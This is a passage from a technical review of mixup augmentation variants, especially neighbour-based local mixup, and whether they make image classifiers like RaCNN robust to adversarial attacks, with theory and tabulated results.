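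Their own remedy, AdaMixUp, learns which mixtures to avoid. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), it trains two extra networks alongside the classifier. One determines how to mix the examples, and the other predicts whether the result would intrude on another class.

People can often see the conflict in a mixed image, but it is harder to spot in text because mixup averages the vectors that represent sentences, and nobody can read the result. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *inversedMixup*, trained an adaptor that passes such a vector to a large language model, which turns it into a sentence. They used it on TREC, a collection of questions sorted into six types.

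One example blends "What is the Milky Way?", which asks for a description, equally with "What year was Mercury discovered?", which asks for a number. The result is "What is the name of this planet?", which asks for an entity, a type that neither original question has. Kong and colleagues call this "outside" intrusion. They also count "inside" intrusion, where the new sentence clearly belongs to the type of one original but its label is split between the two.

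They report that intrusion occurs whatever the mixing ratio, including an outside case at λ = 0.9, where one parent supplies 90% of the blend. When they had GPT-4o, a commercial language model, judge 100 mixed sentences, though, intrusion became rarer as the ratio moved towards one parent.

This is fairly weak evidence for a claim about every ratio, because the published examples cover only two ratios and the language model that writes out the sentence may introduce its own errors. Inside intrusion is also a less serious fault than the banana conflict, since a split label can be too vague without contradicting any real example. The accuracy results are still consistent with the claim. When Kong and colleagues replaced the mixed labels with a single label chosen by a language model, accuracy improved at every ratio they tried. They did not restrict mixing to neighbours, so their results do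 not show whether locality would have helped.

### A different method called Local Mixup

Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*, proposed a method that they also called Local Mixup. It has no retrieval engine and no attention, and it mixes pixels. As in ordinary mixup, it blends random pairs of images, but then it multiplies the loss on each blend by a weight that depends on how far apart the two images are:

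loss = Σ W(i, j) · L(f(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ), λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ)

They tried three versions of W. The first is 1 if one image is among the K nearest neighbours of the other, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if their distance is below a threshold ε, and 0 otherwise. The third decreases smoothly:

W(i, j) = exp(−a · d(i, j))

Here d is the straight-line distance between the two images' pixels, and a sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. When a = 0, the method is ordinary mixup.

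To save computation, Baena and colleagues measure distances only within each training batch, a small random subset of the data. Zhao and Cho's RaCNN searches the whole training set, where the nearest image is usually much closer. Even the strict versions of local mixup are therefore less local than RaCNN.

#### Bias and variance

Baena and colleagues prove how locality affects the lowest-loss prediction when each input is a single number. If training points are evenly spaced on a line and each is blended with its K nearest neighbours on either side, many different blends fall on the same training point, each with its own label. The lowest-loss prediction at that point is the average of these labels. The point's own label makes up 4/(K + 3) of the average, which is 80% for K = 2, half for K = 5 and less than a third for K = 10.

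Increasing K flattens the predictions. If the points form a closed loop, the prediction at every point approaches the average label of the dataset. Baena and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias, the average squared gap between predictions and training labels, and variance, here meaning how much predictions differ between points. As K increases, variance falls to zero and bias rises to the variance of the labels. For independent random labels with variance σ² on an endless line, they bound the variance of the predictions between 16σ²/K² and 8σ²/K when K is large.

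Local mixup is ordinary training when K = 0 and ordinary mixup when K ≥ n, the number of training points. Values in between give a method between the two. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, so two blends seldom land on the same point, and Baena and colleagues say that such direct contradictions are not necessarily to be expected with photographs.

One test of local mixup used two interleaved spirals in two dimensions, one for each class. A straight line between distant points on one spiral often crosses the other, so manifold intrusion is common. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the threshold version of local mixup had a clearly lower error rate than ordinary mixup. The researchers acknowledge that this dataset is especially prone to contradictory blends.

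#### Accuracy on images

On real images, they used the smooth version. The conference paper, *A Local Mixup to Prevent Manifold Intrusion* (Baena, Drumetz and Gripon), reports these error rates with their confidence intervals:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup | Local Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.98% ± 0.03 | 4.13% ± 0.03 | 4.03% ± 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.6% ± 0.27 | 29.23% ± 0.4 | 29.08% ± 0.34 |
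| Fashion-MNIST | 6.20% ± 0.2 | 6.36% ± 0.16 | 5.97% ± 0.2 |
| SVHN | 10.01% ± 0.15 | 8.31% ± 0.14 | 8.20% ± 0.13 |

Local Mixup has the lowest error on all four datasets, but the improvement over mixup is small. On CIFAR-10, the difference is ten images in a test set of 10,000. The intervals for the two methods are separate on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST but overlap on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Baena and colleagues chose the setting a using the test error, which favours their method because ordinary mixup had no equivalent setting to adjust.

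It is also doubtful how much of the improvement comes from locality. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a = 0.003. In a separate experiment on the same dataset, a threshold of 50 was equivalent to unrestricted mixup. If the distances in training were on the same scale, a pair 50 apart still had a weight of exp(−0.15), or 86%. The Fashion-MNIST experiments used a = 0.001. No two Fashion-MNIST images can be more than 28 apart on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so every pair kept at least 97% of its weight. Distant pairs would have lost most of their weight only on SVHN, where a was 0.05.

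The strict versions, which discard distant pairs, did not beat mixup or even ordinary training on these datasets. Baena and colleagues suggest that some distant blends are useful even though others cause intrusion. AdaMixUp discards only the blends that it predicts will intrude. Local Mixup had a lower error than AdaMixUp on CIFAR-10 (3.89% against 4.11%) but a higher error on MNIST (0.54% against 0.49%). On CIFAR-10 it also used fewer parameters, about 0.8 million against 11 million.

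#### No adversarial attacks

Neither version of the paper tests Local Mixup against adversarial attacks. The abstract says ordinary mixup may have "adversarial effects", but this refers to harm from contradictory training examples, not to attacks.

The result most relevant to robustness concerns the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a classifier's output changes as its input changes. A lower constant is better for robustness because small perturbations have less effect. If two points with different labels are a distance d apart, the output must change completely over that distance, so the constant is at least 1/d. Blending images of the same class fills in the space between them and brings the classes closer together. On CIFAR-10, this raised the lower bound from 0.073 with ordinary training to 0.11 with mixup, and the threshold version of local mixup fell in between.

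By this measure, mixing makes robustness harder to achieve, though local mixing does so less than global mixing. But the bound describes the smoothest classifier that could fit the data. A real network may be much steeper, and mixup may still make it smoother.

### Neighbour-guided mixup

A third variant comes from work on tables of data in which one class is rare, such as records of fraudulent payments. Jahin, Abid and Mridha (2025), in *Quantum-Informed Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Mixup Augmentation for Class-Imbalanced Expert Systems*, start with one record, the anchor, and find its five nearest neighbours in the batch. They measure distance between the network's features, so the notion of closeness changes as the network learns. They pick one of the five at random and mix it with the anchor:

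x̃ = λ′x + (1 − λ′)x_neighbour, with λ′ = max(λ, 1 − λ)

The maximum ensures that the anchor always supplies at least half of the blend. If λ comes out at 0.3, λ′ is 0.7.

Jahin and colleagues also define a mixed label, but they do not train on it. The blend keeps the anchor's label, even if the neighbour belongs to another class. So a blend of 70% fraudulent payment and 30% legitimate payment counts as entirely fraudulent. When the legitimate payment is the anchor, blends on its half of the line count as entirely legitimate. Between neighbours of different classes, the target therefore switches abruptly at the midpoint, whereas Zhao and Cho's target changes gradually.

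Jahin and colleagues argue that blends of neighbours stay closer to the data manifold than blends of random pairs. They state this as a proposition but support it with intuition rather than a proof. k-mixup instead keeps partners close by matching the members of two small groups of examples before mixing them.

### The variants side by side

Manifold Mixup, which blends the hidden features of random pairs, completes the comparison.

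| Method | What it mixes | How it chooses partners | How it sets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Pixels of two images | At random | Mixes both labels |
| Manifold Mixup | Features of two images, at a randomly chosen layer | At random | Mixes both labels |
| AdaMixUp (Guo and colleagues) | Pixels | At random, with a learned mixing policy | Mixes the labels |
| Local mixup (Zhao and Cho) | Features of K images | K nearest neighbours among all stored images | Mixes all K labels |
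| Local Mixup (Baena and colleagues) | Pixels of two images | At random, with less weight in the loss for distant pairs | Mixes both labels |
| Neighbour-guided mixup (Jahin and colleagues) | Columns of two table records | One of the five nearest neighbours in the batch | Keeps the anchor's label |
| inversedMixup (Kong and colleagues) | Vectors of two sentences | Without regard to distance | Takes one label from a language model |

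## Why mixing neighbours might make a classifier robust, premise by premise

Zhao and Cho argue for local mixup in a few short paragraphs. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Training examples are sparse, and on-manifold errors lie in the gaps between them.
2. The convex hull of a few neighbours approximates the manifold in such a gap.
3. Training on random blends makes the classifier nearly linear throughout the hull.
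4. A nearly linear classifier keeps its label when the input changes slightly.

If all four premises held, on-manifold adversarial examples would become rare. But the premises are hard to satisfy together, because the closer two neighbours are, the better their hull fits the manifold, and the less distance an attacker has to cover between them.

### Errors lie between training examples

Without local mixup, the classifier g trains on only one point of each hull, and the training loss doesn't depend on what g does in the rest of the hull. Zhao and Cho cite the two-sphere experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, which is consistent with this. The points in that experiment lay much closer to an error than to one another, so the gaps between them left plenty of room for errors.

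But an error close to a training example need not lie between that example and another. The inner sphere has 499 dimensions, and ten neighbours give at most ten directions from any point. An attacker can move the point in any of the other directions. Blending neighbours trains the classifier on the lines and triangles that connect them, so an error slightly off those lines and triangles may remain.

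Local mixup also leaves the gaps between classes mostly empty. If the classes form separate clusters, an example's nearest neighbours belong to its own cluster. Greenewald, Gu and colleagues (2021) point out in *k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport* that mixing an example with its nearest neighbour then gives the classifier no information about the space between clusters. Their method, k-mixup, draws two random groups of k examples, pairs each example in one group with one in the other so that the total squared distance within pairs is as small as possible, and mixes each pair. When k = 1, this is ordinary mixup.

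Suppose there are two equally common, well-separated clusters. Under k-mixup, half of all pairs join different clusters when k = 1, and about a tenth do when k = 32. For large k, these pairs also tend to join the sides of the clusters that face each other. So k-mixup favours close partners but still trains the classifier on points between classes. Zhao and Cho can reply that the space between clusters is off the manifold, where they rely on retrieval. But then local mixup contributes little there.

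### The hull stays close to the manifold

Zhao and Cho build their hulls from features because a blend of two images' features, unlike a blend of their pixels, often corresponds to a plausible image. A flat hull can also fit a curved manifold well if the neighbours are close enough.

Take a circle of radius 1 as the manifold. If two points on it are a distance c apart, the midpoint of the straight line between them lies

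1 − √(1 − c²/4)

off the circle. For points 0.2 apart, that is 0.005. For points 1.8 apart, it is 0.56, more than half the radius. The points are nine times as far apart, and the midpoint is over a hundred times as far from the circle. For short distances the gap is about c²/8, so halving the distance cuts it to a quarter.

The accuracy of the approximation therefore depends on how close the neighbours are relative to how sharply the manifold bends. The 2018 RaCNN paper measures neither. There are several reasons to doubt that neighbouring images are close enough for the approximation to be accurate.

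One factor is the number of dimensions. Greenewald and colleagues show that when k examples are matched on a d-dimensional manifold, the average squared distance between partners shrinks roughly as k to the power −2/d. Halving the distance therefore takes about 2ᵈ times as many examples. The same rule applies to nearest neighbours generally. If the manifold had ten dimensions, like the latent codes that Stutz and colleagues searched, halving the distance would require expanding CIFAR-10 from 50,000 training images to about 51 million. With twenty dimensions, it would require about a million times as many images as CIFAR-10 has now.

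The distances that Baena and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 are also large. Their Lipschitz bound of 0.073 for ordinary training means that the closest two images of different classes are about 13.7 apart, more than a quarter of the threshold of 50 at which every pair can mix. They add that classifying CIFAR-10 images by pixel distance works better than chance but far worse than a good network, so images that are close in pixel distance often belong to different classes.

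The two spheres show what can go wrong when even the nearest neighbours are far apart. The closest two inner points were 1.25 apart, and their midpoint lies 0.22 off the sphere, further than the average distance to the nearest error. On the outer sphere, which has a radius of 1.3, the corresponding pair would be about 1.63 apart, and their midpoint would be 1.01 from the centre. That midpoint would lie almost exactly on the inner sphere but carry the outer sphere's label. Local mixup on the raw coordinates would therefore cause manifold intrusion, which locality is supposed to prevent.

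RaCNN mixes features, and a network may learn features that flatten a curved manifold. If it does, blends of even distant neighbours could stay on the manifold. But ordinary training has no term that rewards flatness. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) points out that the manifold learned by a feature extractor may lack desirable properties, so manifold intrusion can occur in feature space too. Zhao and Cho suggest that a more sophisticated estimator could replace the hull.

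### Random blends make the classifier linear throughout the hull

This is more plausible for RaCNN than for most networks. In the CIFAR-10 model, g has a single hidden layer of 64 units, so its class scores can change slope at most 64 times along any straight line. The mixing weights are also uniformly random, so training can sample any part of the hull.

However, training and attack optimise different things. Local mixup minimises an average over the weights α:

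E over α of L(g(Σ αₖφ(x′ₖ)), Σ αₖy′ₖ)

An attacker who can choose the weights looks for the worst case, given the true label y:

max over α of L(g(Σ αₖφ(x′ₖ)), y)

Suppose all the neighbours are cats, and the loss is 0.01 on 99.9% of the hull and 5 on the rest. The average loss is only 0.015, but g gives "cat" a probability of less than 1% in the remaining 0.1% of the hull.

Some regions that attention can reach are much smaller than that. With ten neighbours, uniform sampling gives one neighbour more than 90% of the weight about once in 100 million draws. The ordinary classification steps train g on such points, but only on those that attention produces for training images.

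Longer training would produce more blends, but it may eventually hurt performance. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes a U-shaped curve for ordinary mixup on many datasets, where performance begins to decay after many epochs. One proposed explanation is that mixed labels act as noise, which the network fits after learning the clean features.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how much the search for bad points matters. For a perturbation δ within the limit ε, they compare the actual loss with a straight-line prediction from the gradient, and take the largest discrepancy:

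γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇L(x)|

A small γ means that the loss is close to linear everywhere within the perturbation limit. Qin and colleagues adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. γ was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more, so training on weak attacks still left the loss far from linear. Random blending doesn't search for attacks at all. The comparison is imperfect, since Qin and colleagues looked at pixel changes and local mixup works on features, but it gives little reason to expect that averaging alone will make the loss more linear where it is least linear.

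#### What the attacker can still move

In RaCNN's CIFAR-10 model, features have 256 dimensions, but the hull of ten neighbours has at most nine. Since g only receives points in this hull, an attacker can move g's input in at most nine dimensions as long as the list of neighbours stays the same.

The attacker still controls where in the hull that point lies, through the attention weights. Local mixup trains g to behave well as the weights vary, but it does not limit how fast they vary with the input, so a tiny change in pixels could still move the point a long way.

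The attacker may also change the list of retrieved neighbours, which gives a different hull that extends in other directions. Local mixup trains g only on the hulls of lists retrieved for training images. Small perturbations can reach only a minute share of the about 2.7 × 10⁴⁰ lists of ten that 50,000 stored images can form, but training may have included none of the lists they reach.

### A linear classifier resists small changes

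Linearity and robustness tend to occur together in practice. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images using a similar measure of deviation from linearity. An ordinary network had an average deviation of 3.55 × 10⁻³ and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. An adversarially trained network had an average deviation of 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 56.16% accuracy under the same attacks.

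That comparison can't separate cause from effect, but Qin and colleagues trained for linearity directly, by adding a penalty on γ and on the slope at the point where the linear prediction fails worst. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, their largest network kept 52.81% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 49.79% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. Linearity can therefore produce robustness when training targets the places where linearity fails.

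It does not follow that any linear classifier is robust. Qin and colleagues prove that

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x)

A perfectly linear loss makes γ zero, but the first term remains, and it is large if the slope is steep. Goodfellow and colleagues described this kind of vulnerability in linear models. But Qin and colleagues show that, under some approximations, a small γ and a small loss on the clean image are enough. This is because the loss can't be negative. If it is near zero at x and nearly linear in every direction, it can't rise steeply one way without falling below zero the other way.

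This argument assumes that an attacker can move the input in either direction without leaving the hull. At a corner, where one neighbour has all the weight, the attacker can only move it towards the other neighbours. Near-linearity inside the hull therefore does not guarantee a gentle slope at the corner.

#### The label still flips at the midpoint

Suppose g's predicted probability of "cat" falls linearly from 100% at an image of a cat to 0% at an image of a dog. The probability is 75% a quarter of the way along and 50% at the midpoint. The label changes just past the midpoint, so an attacker who starts at the cat and moves along this line has to cover half the distance to the dog.

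On the circle from the chord example, that gives:

| Distance between neighbours | Midpoint's distance from the circle | Change needed to flip the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.9 |

Mixing close neighbours produces a hull that follows the manifold, but the label flips over a short distance. Mixing more distant neighbours gives more protection, though along a line that leaves the manifold. Linearity between neighbours keeps the label from flipping sooner than it must, but it doesn't increase the distance between classes.

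The problem disappears when all the neighbours share a class and g gives the same answer throughout the hull. Local mixup probably helps most in this case, and mixing the labels has no effect.

When the neighbours' classes differ, RaCNN can fail even if g is perfectly linear. In the earlier attention example, scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 gave weights of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first two neighbours are cats and the third is a dog, g outputs 80% cat. Raising only the dog's score, to 2.48, gives it just over half the weight, and g predicts "dog", as local mixup trained it to. Whether a small change in pixels can raise the score that much depends on φ and the attention mechanism, not on g.

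### A theorem for ordinary mixup

Ordinary mixup has a more formal argument in its favour. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?*, begin by rewriting a blend as a perturbed training example:

λxᵢ + (1 − λ)r = xᵢ + (1 − λ)(r − xᵢ)

Here r is the randomly chosen partner, so the perturbation points from xᵢ towards r. For the usual classification losses, mixing the labels is equivalent on average to keeping the label yᵢ and drawing λ from a distribution that favours xᵢ. If λ was originally uniform, the partner's average share becomes one third.

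They then expand the loss in powers of 1 − λ:

mixup loss = ordinary loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + a remainder

For two classes, let f(x) be the network's score and p the probability it gives to class 1. Each term is an average over the training examples:

- R₁ = E[1 − λ] · (p − y) · ∇f(x)ᵀE[r − x]. This multiplies the prediction error by the slope towards the average partner.
- R₂ = ½E[(1 − λ)²] · p(1 − p) · E[(∇f(x)ᵀ(r − x))²]. This penalises steep slopes towards partners, whether up or down.
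- R₃ = ½E[(1 − λ)²] · (p − y) · E[(r − x)ᵀ∇²f(x)(r − x)]. This involves the curvature of f and is zero for a network made of straight pieces.

Training with mixup is therefore roughly equivalent to ordinary training with extra loss terms that depend on the classifier's slope and curvature. On a small two-dimensional dataset, this approximate loss stayed close to the actual mixup loss throughout training.

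#### From the expansion to robustness

An attack of L2 size η raises the loss, to a first approximation, by

η · |p − y| · ‖∇f(x)‖

R₁ can match this amount. If the data average to zero, then E[r − x] = −x, so R₁ contains the slope along the line from x to the centre of the data. For the networks covered by the theorem, that slope multiplied by the length of x equals the score f(x). For a correctly classified example, R₁ then equals the first-order damage of an attack of size

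η = E[1 − λ] · ‖x‖ · |cos(∇f(x), x)|

Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as a second-order approximation to the loss under attack. They give a single radius for all examples, using the smallest cosine in the training set and a lower bound on the length of each x.

The theorem applies to two-class classification with the logistic loss, where the model is either linear or a ReLU network. The ReLU network's score f is piecewise linear, with f(x) = ∇f(x)ᵀx and no curvature almost everywhere. The theorem also requires that the norms of the training examples not be too small, and that the model's parameters satisfy a condition that holds once the model classifies every training example correctly.

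The radius may also be small. In an experiment with 100 random points in ten dimensions, the smallest cosine rose from about 0.00002 to 0.061 during training. With uniform λ, a cosine of 0.061 would protect against perturbations of about 2% of the length of x. Many points had much larger cosines, several above 0.8, so the common radius understates the protection of most examples.

#### Why the bound covers only single-step attacks

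The expansion uses the slope of the loss at the original image. FGSM uses the same slope, and the approximation may be good if the perturbation is small. PGD recomputes the slope after every step and can exploit places where it has changed, which a low approximate loss does not rule out. Zhang, Deng and colleagues therefore claim robustness only against small attacks, which tend to be single-step, and leave PGD to future work that might combine mixup with adversarial training.

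The measurements are consistent with this limitation. On SVHN, their mixup network was far more accurate under FGSM than an ordinary one. But *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) tested mixup networks against 20 steps of PGD with a limit of eight brightness levels, and accuracy fell to 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% on CIFAR-100. With a limit of four levels, accuracy was 6.3% and 0.1%.

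### What changes when the partners are neighbours

Greenewald and colleagues prove the same expansion for k-mixup, except that r comes from a separate distribution for each training example. This distribution gives more weight to the points that k-mixup often pairs with that example. The paper does not extend the adversarial bound to k-mixup, so the implications for robustness are inferred from the formulas, not proven.

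The penalty R₂ scales with the squared distance to the partner, so for the same slope it is a hundred times weaker when partners are ten times closer. It also applies only to slopes towards neighbours. If those directions run along the manifold, as Zhao and Cho intend, R₂ does little to directly reduce slopes in directions off the manifold, which is where FGSM and PGD mostly move inputs.

R₁ changes even more, because the theorem's radius comes from the distance between x and the average partner. The average of random partners is the centre of the data, usually far from x, but the average of neighbours may be almost at x. E[r − x] is then close to zero, and most of the guaranteed radius disappears. R₁ can even turn negative if the neighbours lie on the side where the network is more confident.

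RaCNN differs further because its local mixup blends features and gives the input no special role. A similar expansion would describe how g's output changes with the features, but not how the features change with the pixels. So the best theoretical argument for mixup's robustness doesn't support the local version, which removes the distance between mixed points that the argument relies on.

### Regularisation outside the manifold

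Guo and colleagues explain mixup's benefits in nearly the opposite way to Zhao and Cho. They assume that every point on the manifold has exactly one correct label and that points off it have none. A classifier that is right everywhere on the manifold may therefore do anything off it, and many classifiers fit the training data equally well. Mixup narrows the choice by training the classifier to behave linearly between training examples, mostly where no real data exist. Guo and colleagues call this "locally linear out-of-manifold regularization".

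The exception is manifold intrusion, and their proof covers more cases of it than the banana example does. They assume that a real image has a single label, so any split label is wrong for a blend that lands on the manifold. A blend of a 1 and a 5 intrudes if it looks like an 8, as happens with some handwritten digits, but also if it looks like a 1 or a 5.

Zhao and Cho want local mixup's blends to stay on the manifold, but Guo and colleagues' proof implies that every on-manifold blend of neighbours from different classes is an intrusion. One solution is to allow ambiguous images, as Stutz and colleagues' definition does, so that a shape between a 5 and a 6 should have a split label. But the right split depends on how people use the labels, and nothing ensures that it matches the mixing weights.

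The two accounts also lead to different predictions. If mixup works outside the manifold, it should help mainly against attacks that leave the manifold, and mixing points that are too close together would reduce that benefit. If Zhao and Cho are right, mixing neighbours should reduce on-manifold errors in particular.

### Thicker boundaries

Yang and colleagues relate robustness to the width of the zone in which a classifier changes its mind. They draw a line from an image to an adversarial version of it and follow the difference between the probabilities of the two classes. Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of the line on which this difference lies between two chosen values, α and β:

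thickness = E[ ‖xᵣ − xₛ‖ · (share of the line where α < pᵢ − pⱼ < β) ]

A classifier has a thin boundary if it switches from confidence in one class to confidence in another over a short distance. Experiments on CIFAR-10 measured thickness as the distance over which the difference between the two classes' predicted probabilities stayed between α = 0 and β = 0.75. Mixup networks had the thickest boundaries, followed by ordinary networks and then networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

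An appendix to *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* shows that a two-class classifier that fits every mixup example perfectly has the greatest possible worst-case boundary thickness. Between two examples with opposite labels, the difference in class probabilities has to fall from 1 to −1. If it falls quickly over some range of values, the boundary is thin for that range. Fitting mixup perfectly makes the difference fall linearly, which spreads the fall evenly and makes the thinnest range as thick as possible.

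The proof requires a perfect fit, and the appendix leaves open whether an approximate fit has the same property. The solution also isn't unique, and a classifier that zigzags between the two labels can be just as thick by this measure but much less robust.

Thickness also depends on how far apart the mixed examples are. If the classifier's output changes linearly along the line between two examples, it is between 0 and 0.75 for 37.5% of the line. That gives a thickness of 0.675 for examples 1.8 apart and 0.075 for examples 0.2 apart. On this account, mixing across classes helps because the mixed examples are far apart, and local mixup would give thinner boundaries than global mixup.

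Yang and colleagues mixed images that were even farther apart. Their method, noisy mixup, sometimes replaces one of the two images with pure random noise, which has its own class, "NONE". Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the eight-level PGD attack rose from 2.0% to 11.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 0.0% to 1.5%. These defences are still weak, but the gain came from mixing photographs with images far from the manifold.

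## What experiments on neighbour mixing showed

Zhao and Cho tested RaCNN with and without local mixup, and their results show that most of its robustness comes from retrieval rather than mixing. On CIFAR-10, retrieving five neighbours raised accuracy under an FGSM attack from 14% to 43%, and local mixup added another three points. With ten neighbours, local mixup made almost no difference.

### Two ways to attack RaCNN

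The 2018 version of the paper covers five attacks: FGSM, iFGSM, DeepFool, L-BFGS and the Boundary attack. The 2019 version adds the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD. Zhao and Cho describe two scenarios for the attacks.

In the direct attack, the attacker knows everything about RaCNN except the retrieval engine and the stored images. The attacker can therefore use gradients to shift the attention weights, but not to change the list of neighbours.

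In the retrieval attack, the attacker knows the frozen network φ′ used for the lookup and its original classification layers, which together form an ordinary classifier. The attacker makes images that fool this classifier and submits them to RaCNN, hoping that the lookup will return neighbours of the wrong class. The attack never uses RaCNN's own predictions. Neither scenario includes a full adaptive attack, which would target the lookup and the attention weights together.

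On CIFAR-10, the direct attack did much more damage than the retrieval attack. But Zhao and Cho present most of their direct-attack results only as graphs, so the exact figures for CIFAR-10 and SVHN below come from the retrieval attack.

The distance measure in these experiments averages squared changes, which makes the attacks look smaller than they are. A distance of 10⁻⁴ is a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, and 4 × 10⁻⁴ is about 5.1 levels. Changing every value by 8/255, the usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10, would give a distance of 9.8 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice the largest distance in the CIFAR-10 results.

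### What mixing adds to retrieval

This table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the retrieval attack, with distances converted to brightness levels:

| Network | Clean images | FGSM, 2.6 levels | FGSM, 5.1 levels | iFGSM, 2.3 levels | DeepFool, 2.3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 85.15% | 14.05% | 4.22% | 2.59% | 0.34% |
| RaCNN, K = 5 | 72.57% | 42.97% | 24.55% | 45.46% | 60.96% |
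| RaCNN, K = 5, local mixup | 75.60% | 46.37% | 28.11% | 48.12% | 63.55% |
| RaCNN, K = 10 | 79.52% | 52.95% | 33.77% | 55.27% | 71.14% |
| RaCNN, K = 10, local mixup | 80.80% | 53.00% | 33.47% | 54.36% | 71.26% |

Under the weaker FGSM attack, retrieval alone added 29 points with five neighbours and 39 points with ten. Local mixup then added 3.4 points with five neighbours and 0.05 with ten. If Zhao and Cho attacked the whole test set of 10,000 images, 0.05 points is five images. Under the stronger FGSM attack and under iFGSM, the network with ten neighbours did slightly worse with local mixup than without it.

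Even the 3.4-point gain overstates the effect on robustness, because local mixup also raised clean accuracy by 3 points, and a network can't resist an attack on an image it already gets wrong. Under attack, the network with five neighbours kept 59% of its correct answers without local mixup and 61% with it. With ten neighbours, the share fell from 67% to 66%.

Local mixup did more on SVHN:

| Network | Clean images | FGSM, 3.6 levels | FGSM, 5.1 levels | FGSM, 7.2 levels |
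|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.48% | 42.09% | 30.95% | 21.61% |
| RaCNN, K = 5 | 90.78% | 64.87% | 53.31% | 39.44% |
| RaCNN, K = 5, local mixup | 91.64% | 68.31% | 57.20% | 43.73% |
| RaCNN, K = 10 | 92.19% | 64.94% | 52.24% | 37.73% |
| RaCNN, K = 10, local mixup | 92.49% | 68.72% | 57.30% | 43.49% |

With ten neighbours, local mixup raised accuracy by 3.8 points under the weakest of these attacks and 5.8 under the strongest, but raised clean accuracy by only 0.3. This looks like a real gain in robustness, though much smaller than retrieval's. Zhao and Cho report a single figure for each setting, with no error bars, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary if they retrained the networks.

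One proposed explanation is that local mixup helps most when K, the number of neighbours, is small because the number of pairs to cover grows roughly with the square of K, from 10 pairs for five neighbours to 45 for ten. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, but the SVHN results don't, since local mixup helped more there with ten neighbours than with five under every FGSM attack in the table.

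Another possible explanation is the density of the stored images. RaCNN searches 531,000 images of house numbers on SVHN but only 50,000 photographs on CIFAR-10, and house numbers vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles. The neighbours it finds on SVHN are therefore probably closer together, so their convex hull should approximate the manifold better. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether density is the cause.

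### Why retrieval helps

Zhao and Cho attribute RaCNN's robustness largely to the retrieval engine. They found that most images it returned for attacked ImageNet pictures still belonged to the right class or a similar one. In an example from the 2018 version, the engine returned mostly fish for an attacked picture of a fish, though some were of another species.

*Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019) supports this explanation because its defence uses retrieval without mixing. The defence looks up an image's nearest neighbours in a collection of about 50 billion web images and classifies those instead. It worked against various grey-box and black-box attacks, and was more robust when its predictions used features from earlier layers of the network. Zhao and Cho make the related argument that comparing raw pixels would make the lookup robust to any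 change too small for people to notice, but would probably reduce accuracy on clean images.

Some of RaCNN's apparent robustness, however, comes from the way the retrieval attack works. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool was the most effective of the three attacks on the plain network and the least effective on RaCNN. With ten neighbours and local mixup, allowing DeepFool to make larger changes only reduced RaCNN's accuracy from 73.63% at 0.8 levels to 71.26% at 2.3 levels.

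This is probably because DeepFool stops as soon as it has fooled the classifier it is attacking, which in this scenario is not RaCNN. With a limit of 0.8 levels, it had already reduced the plain network's accuracy from 85% to 26%. The plain network was probably also the classifier under attack. If so, most of the images stayed the same when the limit rose, and RaCNN never faced a stronger attack on them.

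### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Zhao and Cho tested only the version with ten neighbours and local mixup, so those results can't separate mixing from retrieval. They count an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five most likely. Under the retrieval attack, the results were:

| Attack | Plain network | RaCNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.98% | 77.68% |
| FGSM, 2.6 levels | 15.00% | 20.17% |
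| FGSM, 5.1 levels | 11.65% | 14.70% |
| iFGSM, 0.8 levels | 9.59% | 77.28% |
| iFGSM, 1.6 levels | 1.82% | 17.67% |
| DeepFool, 0.8 levels | 0.29% | 35.74% |
| DeepFool, 1.6 levels | 0.16% | 35.71% |

In the text of both versions, FGSM reduces RaCNN's accuracy "from 77.68 down to 0.20", but the table gives 20.17%. The 0.20 is probably the same result written as a fraction. RaCNN therefore kept some of its accuracy under attack, but it was only five points ahead of the plain network, after being eleven points behind on clean images.

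The iFGSM results at a single attack size can be misleading. When the typical change is 0.8 levels, RaCNN loses less than half a point and looks almost immune, but it loses another 60 points when the typical change doubles to 1.6 levels.

Zhao and Cho found that the retrieval attack was sometimes more effective than the direct attack on ImageNet, but not on the other two datasets. They don't explain why, but the network's design may be the reason. ImageNet is the only dataset on which RaCNN uses the same frozen network to look up neighbours and to compute the features that attention compares, so an attack on that network can disturb both the list of neighbours and their weights.

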